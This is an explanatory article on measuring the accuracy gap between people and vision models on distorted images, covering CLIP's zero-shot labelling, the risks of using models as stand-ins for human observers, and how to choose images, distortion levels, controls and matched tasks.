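# Comparing human and machine recognition of distorted images, and using CLIP or other models in place of human observers

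## What the comparison measures and how CLIP recognises an image

To compare human and machine recognition, an experimenter has people and computer vision models label the same pictures and counts how often each is right. The experimenter usually distorts the pictures first, for example with blur or noise, because clear pictures produce few errors to compare. The method comes from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how perception changes as a stimulus changes. Engineers use it to judge how well a model recognises distorted images, and vision scientists use it to test whether a model's recognition resembles a person's. Human answers take time and money to collect, so some researchers use another model in place of people. A common choice is CLIP, a family of models from OpenAI that score how well a picture matches a piece of text.

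### The human–model gap

In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) added random noise to grey photographs from 16 categories, including bicycle, dog and bottle. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, noise of width 0.1 shifts every pixel by a random amount between −0.1 and +0.1. Five people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and clicked on one category. Three neural networks labelled pictures from the same pool, choosing from the same 16 categories.

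Without noise, people chose the right category 80.5% of the time, and VGG-16, the best of the three networks, did so 89.9% of the time. At a noise width of 0.1, people's accuracy had barely dropped, while VGG-16's had halved. At 0.35, people were still right on nearly half the pictures, but VGG-16 had fallen to chance level, the accuracy of random guessing (one divided by the number of labels, here 6.25%). It labelled 62.5% of all pictures at that width "dog".

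| Noise width | People | VGG-16 | VGG-16 minus people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.5% | 89.9% | +9.4 points |
| 0.1 | 75.1% | 44.0% | −31.1 points |
| 0.35 | about 46% | about 6% | about −40 points |

Accuracy plotted against noise gives one falling line for people and another for the network. Psychologists call such a line a psychometric curve. The human–model gap is the vertical distance between the two lines at one distortion level d, meaning one setting of whatever controls the strength of the alteration (noise width here, blur width in other studies):

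G(d) = A_model(d) − A_human(d)

A stands for accuracy on the same distorted images. The gap is positive when the model is more accurate and negative when people are. It can change sign as d grows, as it does for VGG-16 somewhere between 0 and 0.1, and an average over all levels would hide that. The gap also shrinks towards zero when the distortion is so heavy that both the model and people are guessing, and a gap of zero then does not show how alike they are. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed human answers for 65 combinations of distortion and strength, and in 11 of them people did not score detectably above chance.

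Either people or models can be ahead because every observer relies on some features of an image more than others, and every distortion destroys some features and spares others. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model affected more than people by a distortion probably relies on features that the distortion destroys, while a model affected less uses something that people ignore or give little weight. In their data, models usually do better than people on clean or barely altered pictures, while people often do better under heavy blur.

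Familiarity with the pictures and distortions also affects accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues took their pictures from the training set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the three networks had learned from that same set. This probably explains part of VGG-16's lead at zero noise. Noise, however, was new to the networks. In preliminary tests, further training on noisy, low-contrast pictures made networks more accurate than people on such pictures, though training on one kind of noise did not help with another. Recent models learn from web pictures that already include plenty of blur and noise, and Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found in *LAION-C* that the best of these models matched or outperformed the best people even on several newly invented distortions.

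Researchers can also create a gap between human and machine accuracy deliberately. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered small photographs heavily, choosing each change so that one particular network kept giving the original, correct label. The network's accuracy stayed at 100%, while in a pilot with five people, human accuracy on the most altered pictures fell to about 8%, a gap of +92 points.

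### Claims that rest on the gap

An adversarial example is usually defined as an image that someone has altered so that a model mislabels it while people still read it correctly. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) requires that the label human annotators most often give the altered image be the one they most often give the original. Only human answers can settle whether an image meets this condition. Yet Fazlija and colleagues found that many papers on attacks that recolour or repaint an image never evaluated the quality of their images, and that others relied on automatic scores known to predict human perception poorly. They also tested the related claim that nobody would notice the alteration, using six attacks and 346 people, and all six attacks failed.

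A model that scores 25% on distorted pictures may lack robustness, or the distortion may have removed the object. A human curve helps to separate these explanations, because if people still do well at a given level of distortion, the picture must contain enough to recognise the object. When people do badly, the picture may still contain usable information that an untrained observer, human or machine, misses. Li and colleagues trained one model further on their own distortions, and its accuracy on pictures covered with pasted-on image patches rose from 24.6% to 67.4%.

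A CAPTCHA, the puzzle that a website sets to keep out bots, works only if there is a large negative gap. It assumes, as *COGNITION* (2025) puts it, an ability that only humans possess. That assumption is now weaker. In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) solved 58% of one type of Google's reCAPTCHA image challenges with CLIP, running it on a local machine without training it for the task. They suggest that such puzzles may no longer be useful. Results vary by puzzle type, however. *CAPTURE* (2025) covers 25 sub-types from 31 vendors, and the 11 models it tested still scored below people. *COGNITION* reports that models solve most recognition puzzles easily but do badly at counting dice or clicking on things in order.

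Vision scientists set the hardest requirement, because a network that models human sight needs a gap near zero at every distortion level and should also fail on the pictures that people get wrong. Xu and colleagues found that one person's errors predict another person's errors better than they predict a model's.

### Classifiers, networks and perturbations

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each label on a list. The label with the highest score is the classifier's answer. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which compute these scores through long chains of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, until the right labels tend to score highest on example pictures.

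VGG-16 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture. Each filter responds to a local pattern such as an edge or a texture, and further layers of filters combine these responses into larger patterns. The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) instead receives the picture as a sequence of square patches, much as a language model receives words. Each layer updates the description of every patch using all the others, so distant parts of the picture can affect each other from the first layer.

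A perturbation is what the experimenter adds to an image's original pixel values. It may be random, like the noise on the bicycle, or calculated from a particular network's weights, as in Borji's images. A calculated perturbation can affect that network differently from any other observer. Two perturbations that change the pixels by the same total amount can therefore produce very different images, both to the eye and to a model.

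### How CLIP labels an image

CLIP is a vision-language model, trained on images together with text. Its image encoder f, either a convolutional network or a vision transformer, turns a picture into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Its text encoder g turns a sentence into a vector with the same number of entries. CLIP scales both vectors to length one and scores how well the picture and sentence match by the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

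Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the encoders on 400 million pictures from the internet, each with the text that went with it. A training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of 32,768 matched pairs and encode every picture and every text.
2. Compute the cosine of each picture with each text. That makes just over a billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are true pairs.
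3. For each picture, treat all the texts in the batch as a multiple-choice list, and compute a penalty that grows as the probability of the true text falls. Do the same for each text with the pictures as the choices.
4. Adjust the weights of both encoders to reduce the average penalty, which pushes the cosines of true pairs up and those of false pairs down.

The penalty depends only on how the true text scores relative to the other texts in the batch, so training does not set an absolute cosine similarity for a good match.

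Labelling then needs no further training, which is why it goes by the name of zero-shot classification. The user writes a sentence t_y for every label y, typically "A photo of a dog", "A photo of a cat" and so on, and CLIP compares the picture x with each:

p(y|x) = softmax( cos(f(x), g(t_y)) / T )

Softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The temperature, T, controls how strongly small differences in cosine affect these numbers. CLIP learns T during training, and Radford and colleagues did not let it fall below 0.01. Their best model labelled 76.2% of ImageNet's test pictures correctly this way, choosing from 1,000 labels, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training pictures.

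The wording of the sentences affects the result, so the sentences are part of the instrument when CLIP is used for measurement. The word "crane" alone could mean a bird or a machine, and putting the label into "A photo of a …" improved accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3%.

Suppose a picture of a dog has cosines of 0.28 with the dog sentence, 0.25 with the cat sentence and 0.22 with the bottle sentence. Dividing by T = 0.01 gives 28, 25 and 22. Softmax depends only on the differences between these numbers, so the three weights are in the ratio 1 to e⁻³ to e⁻⁶, or 1 to 0.050 to 0.0025. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002, so a cosine lead of 0.03 is enough to put nearly all the probability on the dog sentence.

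Lowering all three cosines by 0.10, to 0.18, 0.15 and 0.12, leaves the probabilities unchanged. The formula can therefore give a high probability to a label that fits the image poorly. In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) measured an average cosine of about 0.27 between clear photographs and their correct labels in an open version of CLIP, and about 0.18 between a blank white canvas and the same labels. If a blank canvas had a cosine of 0.18 with "dog" and 0.15 and 0.12 with the other two labels, the formula would still give "dog" a probability of 95%.

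If "dog" is removed from the list in the example with the first three cosines, "cat" gets a probability of 0.95. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, removing the true label from the list each time. CLIP put a wrong label on all 50,000, because its output ranks the listed labels and the rule has no built-in way to report that none of them fits or that the picture is unreadable.

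Users can discard CLIP's answers when its confidence falls below a threshold, which helps somewhat. Miller and colleagues tested a threshold on CLIP's top probability that kept 95% of its correct answers. Only 46% of the accepted answers were correct, which works out at about 34,000 of the 50,000 wrong labels getting through. A threshold on the raw cosine did slightly worse. These were clear photographs with the correct label missing, so the figures do not carry over directly to ruined photographs with the label present, but they give little reason to trust CLIP's confidence as a test of readability. People can report that they do not recognise an image if the experimenter gives them the option. Borji's five participants chose "cannot tell" on about four in five trials at the strongest alterations.

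### Letting a model answer for people

A stand-in is a model or formula whose output a researcher uses in place of human answers. Papers often call it a proxy. The researcher puts the stand-in's accuracy where A_human belongs and calculates the gap as before. Subtracting the true gap from this estimate leaves

error(d) = A_human(d) − A_stand-in(d)

which is the stand-in's own human–model gap with the sign reversed. So the estimate is only as good as the stand-in's match with people on those particular images, and nobody can know how good that is without some human answers.

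The noise experiment shows that using a model in place of human observers can give a badly wrong result. At noise width 0.1, GoogLeNet, another of the three networks, scored 34.0%. VGG-16 scored ten points higher than GoogLeNet but 31 points lower than the human observers. If Geirhos and colleagues had used GoogLeNet in place of people, they would have concluded that VGG-16 was better than human vision. Comparing the two networks could not have revealed that both broke down under noise that hardly affected people.

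Images built to suit one network raise a different problem. A second network may fail on such an image merely because the perturbation was made for the first, or succeed because the two networks are alike. Borji concedes that using a second convolutional network in place of human observers conflates human recognition with transfer between networks, and therefore also uses CLIP.

CLIP is a better candidate to replace human observers than a second classifier because its training was much broader. In tests by Xu and colleagues, vision-language models, including CLIP, most consistently came closest to human error patterns. But CLIP's image encoder is the same type of network as many of the models being tested, and the same study found that models of the same broad type differ from people in similar ways, especially under heavy distortion.

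Models trained separately can still make the same mistakes. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) documents questions on which three independently trained vision-language models gave the same wrong answer with high confidence, even though their image encoders had registered the relevant part of the picture. *HumanSightBench* (2026) describes failures shared by four leading models, including GPT-6 Astra. They miss an animal hidden in zigzag stripes, and they correct the spelling when transcribing a misspelled word. These cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how often models share mistakes. But if a researcher asked several such models to read a misspelled sign, most of them could give the corrected spelling with high confidence.

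## Choosing the images, the distortions and the controls

A gap between humans and models on distorted images can come from the distortion itself, from ambiguous images, or from one side's earlier practice with the distortion. Distortion levels so easy or so hard that everybody scores the same can hide a gap. Experimenters have to deal with most of these problems before running any trials.

### The source images

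A suitable picture shows one object that fits exactly one label on the list. For *LAION-C*, Li and colleagues drew random candidates from ImageNet's validation pictures for 16 broad classes, such as bird, boat and tool, then checked them by hand. They removed pictures that also contained an object from a second class, such as a dog with a ball, because two answers would be right and only one would score. They also removed pictures that a person could label only with specific cultural knowledge. Broad classes also require less specialist knowledge than ImageNet's own 1,000 labels, which few people know in full and which include over a hundred breeds of dog.

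A comparison needs the accuracy of both people and models on the undistorted pictures. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, chose eight classes, including flamingo, elephant and crocodile, because they were easy. People labelled 99.3% of the undistorted pictures correctly after seeing each for a tenth of a second, and the networks did about as well, so any gap on the distorted pictures had to come from the distortion. However, colour alone may be enough to recognise such simple classes, and Dodge and Karam accept that harder ones might produce a larger gap. Borji's pictures had the opposite problem, because they were only 32 pixels wide and people got 15% of them wrong before he altered anything.

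Borji also kept only pictures that the tested network labelled correctly, which fixes the network's undistorted accuracy at 100% in advance. The gap at level zero is then 100 − 85 = +15 points. On its full test set the network scored 93.5%, so without the selection the gap would have been nearer +8.5 points, assuming that people did equally well on the pictures he left out. Because Borji's altered pictures are label-keeping images, meaning that the network's answer stays correct, its accuracy is 100% at every level, and the gap becomes

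G(d) = 1 − A_human(d)

That measures only human accuracy. It suits Borji's question of whether people can still recognise pictures that the network labels correctly, but the 100% doesn't measure how robust the network is in general.

Keeping only the pictures that both people and the network get right biases the comparison against people. A network normally gives the same answer to the same picture, but a person who got a picture right once, perhaps by a lucky guess, may get it wrong the next time. Human accuracy on the selected pictures would therefore drop on a second showing even without distortion. It is safer to have people outside the study check the labels, keep every picture that passes, and report the accuracy of both people and the network on the undistorted pictures.

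### What each distortion removes

An observer can recognise an object by its outline, texture, colours, parts or surroundings. The main families of distortion damage different cues.

| Family | What it does | What it damages most | What largely survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur (low-pass filtering) | Averages neighbouring pixels | Texture and sharp edges | Layout and colour |
| High-pass filtering | Keeps only fine detail | Broad areas of light and shade | Thin outlines |
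| Noise | Adds random values to pixels | Fine detail, by masking it | Large shapes |
| Low contrast | Pulls all values towards grey | Differences between light and dark | Layout and faint outlines |
| Occlusion | Covers parts of the picture | Object parts and continuous outlines | Background and uncovered parts |
| Tiling | Replaces or relights squares in a grid | Local texture and edges | Overall layout |
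| Adversarial change | Adds a pattern calculated from one model | Depends on the model and the attacker's aim | Whatever that aim requires |

Blur and noise both hide fine detail, but blur removes rapid changes from pixel to pixel and noise adds them, as Dodge and Karam point out. A result for one is therefore weak evidence about the other.

Most distortions also do more than their name suggests. The Mosaic distortion in *LAION-C* replaces each square of the picture with a small photograph of similar average colour, which destroys local edges and adds irrelevant objects. In its Stickers distortion, the pasted-on patches cover about 92% of the object at the strongest setting, yet some models still find the right label. Li and colleagues suspect that these models use the visible background. An experimenter could check this by testing the models on pictures with the object completely covered,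 because any accuracy above chance would then have to come from the background.

Adversarial changes are the hardest to describe in terms of cues, because the attacker calculates them for one model. Borji altered images while keeping their labels the same, and found that texture disappeared long before outlines did.

The distortion must also not change the correct answer. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, altered the pictures in multiple-choice questions and measured how much accuracy vision-language models lost. Inverting the colours lowered the accuracy of nine models by an average of 10.1 percentage points on MMBench, a set of general questions about pictures, and mirroring the pictures lowered it by 6.9. But inversion changes the right answer to a question about the colour of a car, and mirroring swaps left and right, so some answers marked wrong may have been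 correct for the altered picture. Object labels such as "dog" mostly avoid this problem.

### Whether blur and noise are still new to models

Li and colleagues argue that blur and noise no longer test how a model handles out-of-distribution pictures, meaning pictures unlike its training data. Many open versions of CLIP were trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures. The researchers searched LAION for the effects in ImageNet-C, a standard set of blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded ImageNet pictures, and easily found similar examples. A model may therefore score well on ImageNet-C because it saw similar distortions in training. *LAION-C* instead uses six artificial distortions that are rare on the web.

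To support this with a number, they measured how far each set lies from LAION. The distance was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for *LAION-C*. The measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two collections of pictures after an image encoder has turned every picture into a feature vector. If μ is the average vector of a collection and Σ is its covariance matrix, which describes how the vectors spread around that average, then

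FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature of standard deviation σ, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)². So two collections can be far apart because their averages differ or because one is more varied than the other.

Li and colleagues used an encoder that had gone through CLIP training, so the FID measures how much the pictures differ in CLIP's features. Distortions change these features in ways unrelated to novelty. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Bao and colleagues that common distortions shrink the spread of CLIP's feature vectors, and that stronger distortions shrink it more. A smaller spread is enough to raise the FID, so the FID of 70 may partly reflect stronger distortion. The FID also doesn't reliably track visible difference. According to *On the Separation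 of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026), almost invisible changes can move a picture a long way in CLIP's feature space. Those changes were deliberately calculated using CLIP, so they show only that such a mismatch is possible.

The two figures also lack a baseline. ImageNet and LAION contain different kinds of pictures, so some of the 40 would remain even without distortion. Measuring the distance between LAION and undistorted ImageNet pictures would show how much.

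Li and colleagues provide better evidence of novelty by giving one web-trained model further training. On the strongest level of Vertical Lines, which redraws a picture as short, bent strokes, the training raised accuracy from 19.4% to 90.0%, so the model had mainly lacked practice. On the strongest Mosaic pictures, accuracy rose only from 14.7% to 47.7%, so either lack of practice explains less of the failure there or the training was too short. If similar training with blur hardly raised accuracy on pictures that people can still read, lack of practice would be an unlikely explanation for the model's errors.

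A model trained on web pictures may handle noise badly even if many of those pictures are noisy. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, tested 1,174 models and found CLIP-trained vision transformers more vulnerable to Gaussian noise (random values from a bell curve) than transformers trained on labelled pictures. They attribute most of the difference to how pictures are prepared. Before a picture enters the network, software subtracts an average from every pixel value and divides the result by a constant s, so noise of width σ becomes noise of width σ/s. Many of the other transformers use s = 0.5, while CLIP uses roughly 0.26 to 0.28, which makes the noise up to 1.91 times as large. The division also increases the picture's own contrast, so this ratio limits how much more harm the noise can do but does not predict accuracy. *BATCLIP* (2024) also found that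 a version of CLIP classified only 37.92% of small pictures from ten classes correctly under the strongest Gaussian noise. Exposure to noisy pictures in training probably helps with mild noise, but we can't assume it makes severe noise easy.

Dodge and Karam made the older complaint about fairness, that the 2017 noise experiment by Geirhos and colleagues favoured human observers, who may have seen distorted pictures before, over networks that had not trained on any. In their own study, they trained three networks on an even mix of clean and distorted pictures. This brought the networks close to human accuracy at most distortion levels, though people were still more accurate at the strongest.

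Experimenters cannot equalize the prior experience of people and models, because people have no finite training set to inspect, as Xu and colleagues note. They can still report which distortions each model was trained on, and test the model before and after training on the distortion being studied. Including at least one distortion unfamiliar to both people and models also helps.

### Setting the levels

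Software settings, such as a blur radius or a number of stickers, cannot be compared across distortions, and even within one distortion, equal steps can have very unequal effects. The weakest Stickers level in *LAION-C* uses 100 patches and already covers 66% of the object. Going from 400 patches to 1,200 raises the coverage only from 86% to 92%.

The same noise setting can also result in different amounts of noise for different models. Kim and colleagues calculate that shrinking a picture from 384 to 224 pixels a side, with the usual smoothing, leaves about a third of the noise energy in each remaining pixel. A model that shrinks its input this way therefore gets a less noisy picture than a person who sees it at full size. Resizing every picture before adding the noise avoids this.

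*VLM-RobustBench* shows that the severity setting of a distortion can be a poor predictor of how far a model's score will fall. The final version covers 15 models and 49 types of distortion, most of them at three levels, for 133 settings in all. The figures below come from nine models in an earlier version. Darkening pictures to a tenth of their brightness, the strongest setting, lowered these models' MMBench scores by an average of only 1.6 points. The weakest setting of glass blur, which jumbles neighbouring pixels as frosted glass does, lowered them by 8.1 points. For one family of models, InternVL3.5, glass blur even became less harmful as its setting rose, with the average loss going from 9.8 to 8.3 to 7.1 points. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from upsampling, which resamples the picture at a larger scale.

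| | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which a higher level caused a smaller loss | 30.2% | 56.1% |
| Average rank correlation between level and loss | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Average loss when the picture is missing altogether | 46.7 points | 11.9 points |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the loss grew at every step. MMMU-Pro has harder, exam-style questions, and the last row of the table shows that models depend much less on its pictures.

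The first row probably makes the levels look more disordered than they are. Saxena and colleagues count every reversal, however small, and at the lowest level about 80% of the results on MMBench were no more than one point below the undistorted score. With losses that small, a handful of the 869 questions can change which level looks worse. The contrast between darkening and glass blur is too big to explain this way. The benchmark's designers ordered the levels by how strong the distortion looked and did not measure human accuracy, so the benchmark cannot show whether people would also have struggled with mild glass blur.

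Human accuracy is the better guide for setting distortion levels in a comparison with people. In a pilot, a few observers can try a wide range of settings. The experimenter then picks one at which they do almost as well as on undistorted pictures, one at which they are at chance, and several in between. Li and colleagues aimed for a similar range, but set the top level of each distortion so that either people or one particular vision transformer fell to chance. If the transformer falls to chance first, people may still recognise many of the pictures at the top level, and the experiment doesn't measure the rest of their decline.

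Xu and colleagues also rank distortions by how much they lower human accuracy. Of their 65 conditions, 11 left people not detectably above chance, and 7 were not measurably harder than undistorted pictures. In the other 47, human accuracy was clearly lower but still above chance, and these conditions are the most useful for telling observers apart.

Testing every picture at every level takes many trials, and people start to remember the pictures. Dodge and Karam therefore started with the strongest level and, once an observer had labelled a picture correctly, counted all weaker levels of that picture as correct too. The assumption that weaker distortion is always easier can fail for models, as glass blur shows. The procedure also inflates the scores of observers who guess. With eight labels, an observer who guesses afresh each time is right 12.5% of the time, but would score 1 − (7/8)³, or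 33%, by the third-strongest level. A network that gives the same label to every heavily distorted picture, as some did in this study, gains nothing from repeated attempts, so the method could exaggerate people's advantage at high levels. Showing each person a picture at only one level, and assigning pictures to levels at random, avoids both problems.

### Controls

The basic control is to mix undistorted images in among the distorted ones. They show how accurate humans and models are without the distortion, and they reveal participants who have stopped paying attention.

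A second kind of control reproduces a distortion's side effect without the distortion itself. Shuffling the squares of a picture, for example, also creates visible borders between them. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (2026) found that CLIP often labelled scrambled regions as human. To test whether the borders were responsible, it drew an 8 × 8 grid of lines over intact regions, which added edges but left the content in place. The same control would suit any of the tiling distortions.

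The matched-noise control separates the pattern of a change from its size. If people fail on a picture after an adversarial change, the particular pattern may have done the damage, or any change of that size might have. Borji compares each altered picture x′ with a version of the original x that carries an equal amount of random noise:

1. Calculate the change, δ = x′ − x, and its length ‖δ‖₂, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. This is the L2 distance between the two pictures.
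2. Draw a random value from a normal distribution for every pixel value. Together these form the noise z.
3. Rescale the noise to the same length: n = z · ‖δ‖₂ / ‖z‖₂.
4. Add it to the original and cut off anything outside the permitted range: x_control = clip(x + n), with values between 0 and 1.

Borji's small colour pictures have 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. At his largest distance, 16, the noise typically changes each value by 16/√3,072, or about 0.29 on the scale from 0 to 1.

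Noise that strong pushes some pixel values beyond the limits of the scale, and these values have to be clipped. A black pixel can only get brighter, so clipping removes about half of its squared change on average. Clipping always moves the control picture closer to the original, so the control ends up less distorted than intended, especially in pictures with large dark or bright areas. The remedy is to multiply z by a factor, clip, measure the distance, and adjust the factor until the distance after clipping equals ‖δ‖₂.

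Two changes to an image can have the same pixel distance but not be equally visible. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives two examples. Rotating a picture slightly changes a great many pixel values, though people hardly notice, while removing a few important edges changes very few values but can alter what people see.

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), 42 people strengthened a change to a photograph step by step until they could just see it. On a picture of a macaw, the median L2 distance at that point was about 1,049 for an adversarial pattern and about four times as much, 4,402, for an even shift of all pixel values (on a brightness scale from 0 to 255).

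Another way of calculating distance would not solve the problem. The L2 distance belongs to a family called p-norms, which differ in how much weight they give to large changes. If s pixel values each change by a, every p-norm gives a distance of a · s^(1/p), wherever the pixels are. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in a picture of a cat, either at scattered points or around the eyes. For equal a, every p-norm gives both changes the same distance, but people needed a median of 62 brightness steps to notice the scattered points and only 37 to notice the change around the eyes. Three other measures, including one based on a neural network's features, did not match human perception either. The experiment tested when people notice a change, which happens well before they stop recognising the object. But the mismatch arises because pixel distance ignores where a change falls and what pattern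 it makes, and that applies to recognition too.

If people recognise adversarially altered pictures better or worse than their matched-noise controls, the pattern of the change matters at that pixel distance. The result does not show that the two versions looked equally degraded. Part of the difference may come from the kind of noise, since independent pixel noise has much more fine grain than most photographs. Phase scrambling makes a closer control because it keeps the amount of coarse and fine detail but randomises where that detail lies. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* used it on regions of photographs. Applying it to the change δ instead would give a random pattern with the same length and the same mixture of coarse and fine detail, although clipping would still need correcting.

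An experimenter can also match the two conditions for human accuracy by raising the noise until people recognise noisy pictures as often as altered ones. The experimenter can then compare the model's accuracy on two sets of pictures that people find equally hard.

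## Giving people and models the same task

People and a model can be given the same pictures but different tasks. A person may have a fifth of a second to look and 16 labels to choose from, while the model has 1,000 labels and no time limit. Such differences can raise or lower accuracy on one side only, and the resulting change in the accuracy gap can be mistaken for a difference in recognition.

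### The Tübingen protocol

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, describe a laboratory procedure that removes many of these differences. They used it to collect 82,880 human answers to pictures with twelve kinds of distortion. The observer sits in a dark room, 123 cm from the screen, with a chin rest to keep the distance constant. Each trial lasts 2.2 seconds:

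1. A small square appears in the centre of the screen for 300 milliseconds (ms), so that the observer looks there.
2. The picture replaces it for 200 ms.
3. A mask, which is a patch of random noise with both coarse and fine detail, covers the same spot for 200 ms.
4. Sixteen icons appear for 1,500 ms, and the observer clicks on one. Observers may change their minds, and the last click counts. If unsure, they guess.

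The icons stand for airplane, bear, bicycle, bird, boat, bottle, car, cat, chair, clock, dog, elephant, keyboard, knife, oven and truck. These are the names people naturally use ("dog", rarely "German shepherd"). Before the experiment, observers name every icon to show that they understand it, then practise for about ten minutes. A typical session has 1,280 trials and takes 47 minutes plus breaks. Every category comes up equally often, and nobody sees the same picture twice.

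The short display and the mask are meant to make human vision work more like the networks in the study, which pass a picture through their layers once, in one direction. The brain also sends signals back from later visual areas to earlier ones, and the mask limits this feedback as far as an experiment can.

The networks assign probabilities to ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so their output has to be converted to the 16 categories. Geirhos and colleagues ignored every class outside those categories, added up the probabilities of the classes inside each one, and took the category with the highest total as the network's answer.

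In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), which kept most of the protocol for another 85,120 trials with 90 people, the conversion takes an average where the earlier one took a sum. The reason is that the 16 categories cover 227 ImageNet classes very unevenly, with breeds of dog making up about half. A network trained on roughly equal numbers of pictures per class has in effect learned that dogs are common. In the experiment they are no more common than knives. Let p_i be the network's probability for class i, and n_k the number of classes in category k. Bayes' rule corrects for the change by multiplying each p_i by its new prior probability, 1/(16·n_k), and dividing by the old one, 1/1,000. The 16 and the 1,000 are the same for every class and drop out of the comparison, which leaves

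score(k) = (1/n_k) · Σ p_i, summed over the classes i in category k

Suppose a network shown a noisy picture assigns a probability of 0.002 to each of 110 dog breeds and 0.02 to each of five kinds of bottle. Summing the probabilities in each category gives 0.22 for dogs and 0.10 for bottles, so the answer is "dog", but averaging them gives 0.002 and 0.02, which changes the answer to "bottle".

Averaging is the best rule only if the network's probabilities are accurate. Under averaging, a network that gives 0.90 to "beagle" and 0.05 to one kind of bottle would answer "bottle", because 0.90 divided by 110 dog classes is less than 0.05 divided by 5 bottle classes. The gap between people and models is therefore worth computing with both averaging and summing. In the 2018 experiments, one network tended to answer "dog" or "bird" when the distortion was heavy. Summing may have contributed to this,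 since both categories contain many classes, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the same network answered "bottle" to almost every picture with strong uniform noise.

CLIP needs no conversion, since the user can write 16 sentences. Its developers found that using a dataset's own class names instead of pooled ImageNet classes improved CLIP's average robustness on unusual photographs by 5%, though most of the gain came from a few datasets.

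### The labels on offer

The number of labels changes the size of the gap between human and model accuracy. Suppose that people recognise 80% of the pictures at some distortion level, a model recognises 40%, and both guess at random on the rest. With 16 labels, people score 81.25% and the model scores 43.75%, a gap of −37.5 points. With two labels, they score 90% and 70%, a gap of −20 points, although each still recognises the same share of the pictures.

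The choice of wrong labels on the list also matters. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) used 48 abstract patterns that AlexNet, an early convolutional network, had labelled as familiar objects such as a pinwheel or a bagel. They told people online that a machine had named the pictures, and asked them to guess which name it gave. About 200 people took part in each version, with no time limit.

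| Labels on offer | People who agreed with the network more than chance | Images with more agreement than chance |
|---|---|---|
| The network's label and a random one | 98% | 94% |
| The network's first and second choices | 91% | 71% |
| All 48 labels | 88% | 79% |
| All 48, with the question "What is this?" | 90% | 81% |

In the version with a random alternative, 74% of all answers matched the network's. The percentages in the table are higher because they count everyone who beat chance, which is only 2% with 48 labels. Still, people clearly saw some of what had driven the network's answer, even when the experimenters just asked them to label the picture.

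Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could have named these objects without a list. They argue that a person can think a pattern looks like a bagel without thinking it is one, whereas a classifier must pick its best label either way. Someone free to answer "orange blobs" would therefore appear to differ more from the network than someone who has to choose from the network's list.

People may also not know what a label means. The 2021 paper that introduced CLIP compared it with people on 3,669 photographs of cats and dogs from 37 breeds. Five people labelled each photograph with a breed or "I don't know", without searching the internet. In further rounds, people were shown one or two example photographs of each breed. CLIP scored 93.5% without examples.

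| Examples per breed | People's accuracy | Accuracy when they named a breed | CLIP minus people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 69.7% | +39.8 points |
| One | 75.7% | 78.5% | +17.8 points |
| Two | 75.7% | 79.2% | +17.8 points |

Showing people one photograph of each breed narrowed the 40-point gap between them and CLIP by 22 points. The photographs showed them what a name like "Havanese" refers to, without improving their eyesight. CLIP could have learned the names from its captioned training pictures. Nearly all of the improvement came on photographs that people had been unsure about. Carelessness probably doesn't explain their low first score, because they reached 94% on a set of everyday objects.

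The remaining 18 points are harder to interpret. CLIP may really be better at telling breeds apart, or one or two photographs may be too few to show how much a breed varies. To avoid using names at all, an experimenter can show two photographs and ask whether the animals are the same breed.

### Allowing "cannot tell"

The two accuracy columns in the pet test imply that people chose "I don't know" for roughly 23% of the photographs when they had no examples, and for about 4% when they had one. These answers counted as wrong, while CLIP had to name a breed every time. Random guesses would have added less than a point to the human score. But someone hesitating between two similar breeds guesses much better than that. If people with no examples had guessed instead and been right half the time, they would have scored about 65% rather than 54%.

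The option has a larger effect on badly distorted pictures. In Borji's pilot, people used it so often on the most altered pictures that their accuracy could not exceed about 20%, however well they might have guessed. People also differ in how sure they want to be before they answer, so when the option is available, their accuracy depends on their caution as well as on how well they see.

Leaving out a "don't know" option also loses information, because a lucky guess then looks the same as recognition. A good compromise is to require a label on every trial and then ask whether the observer recognised the object or guessed. The labels give an accuracy to compare with the model's, and the second answer shows how many pictures people said they recognised.

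### Viewing time

People can look at a picture for longer, but a standard classifier does the same amount of computation for every picture. The choice of viewing time can therefore decide the result of the comparison.

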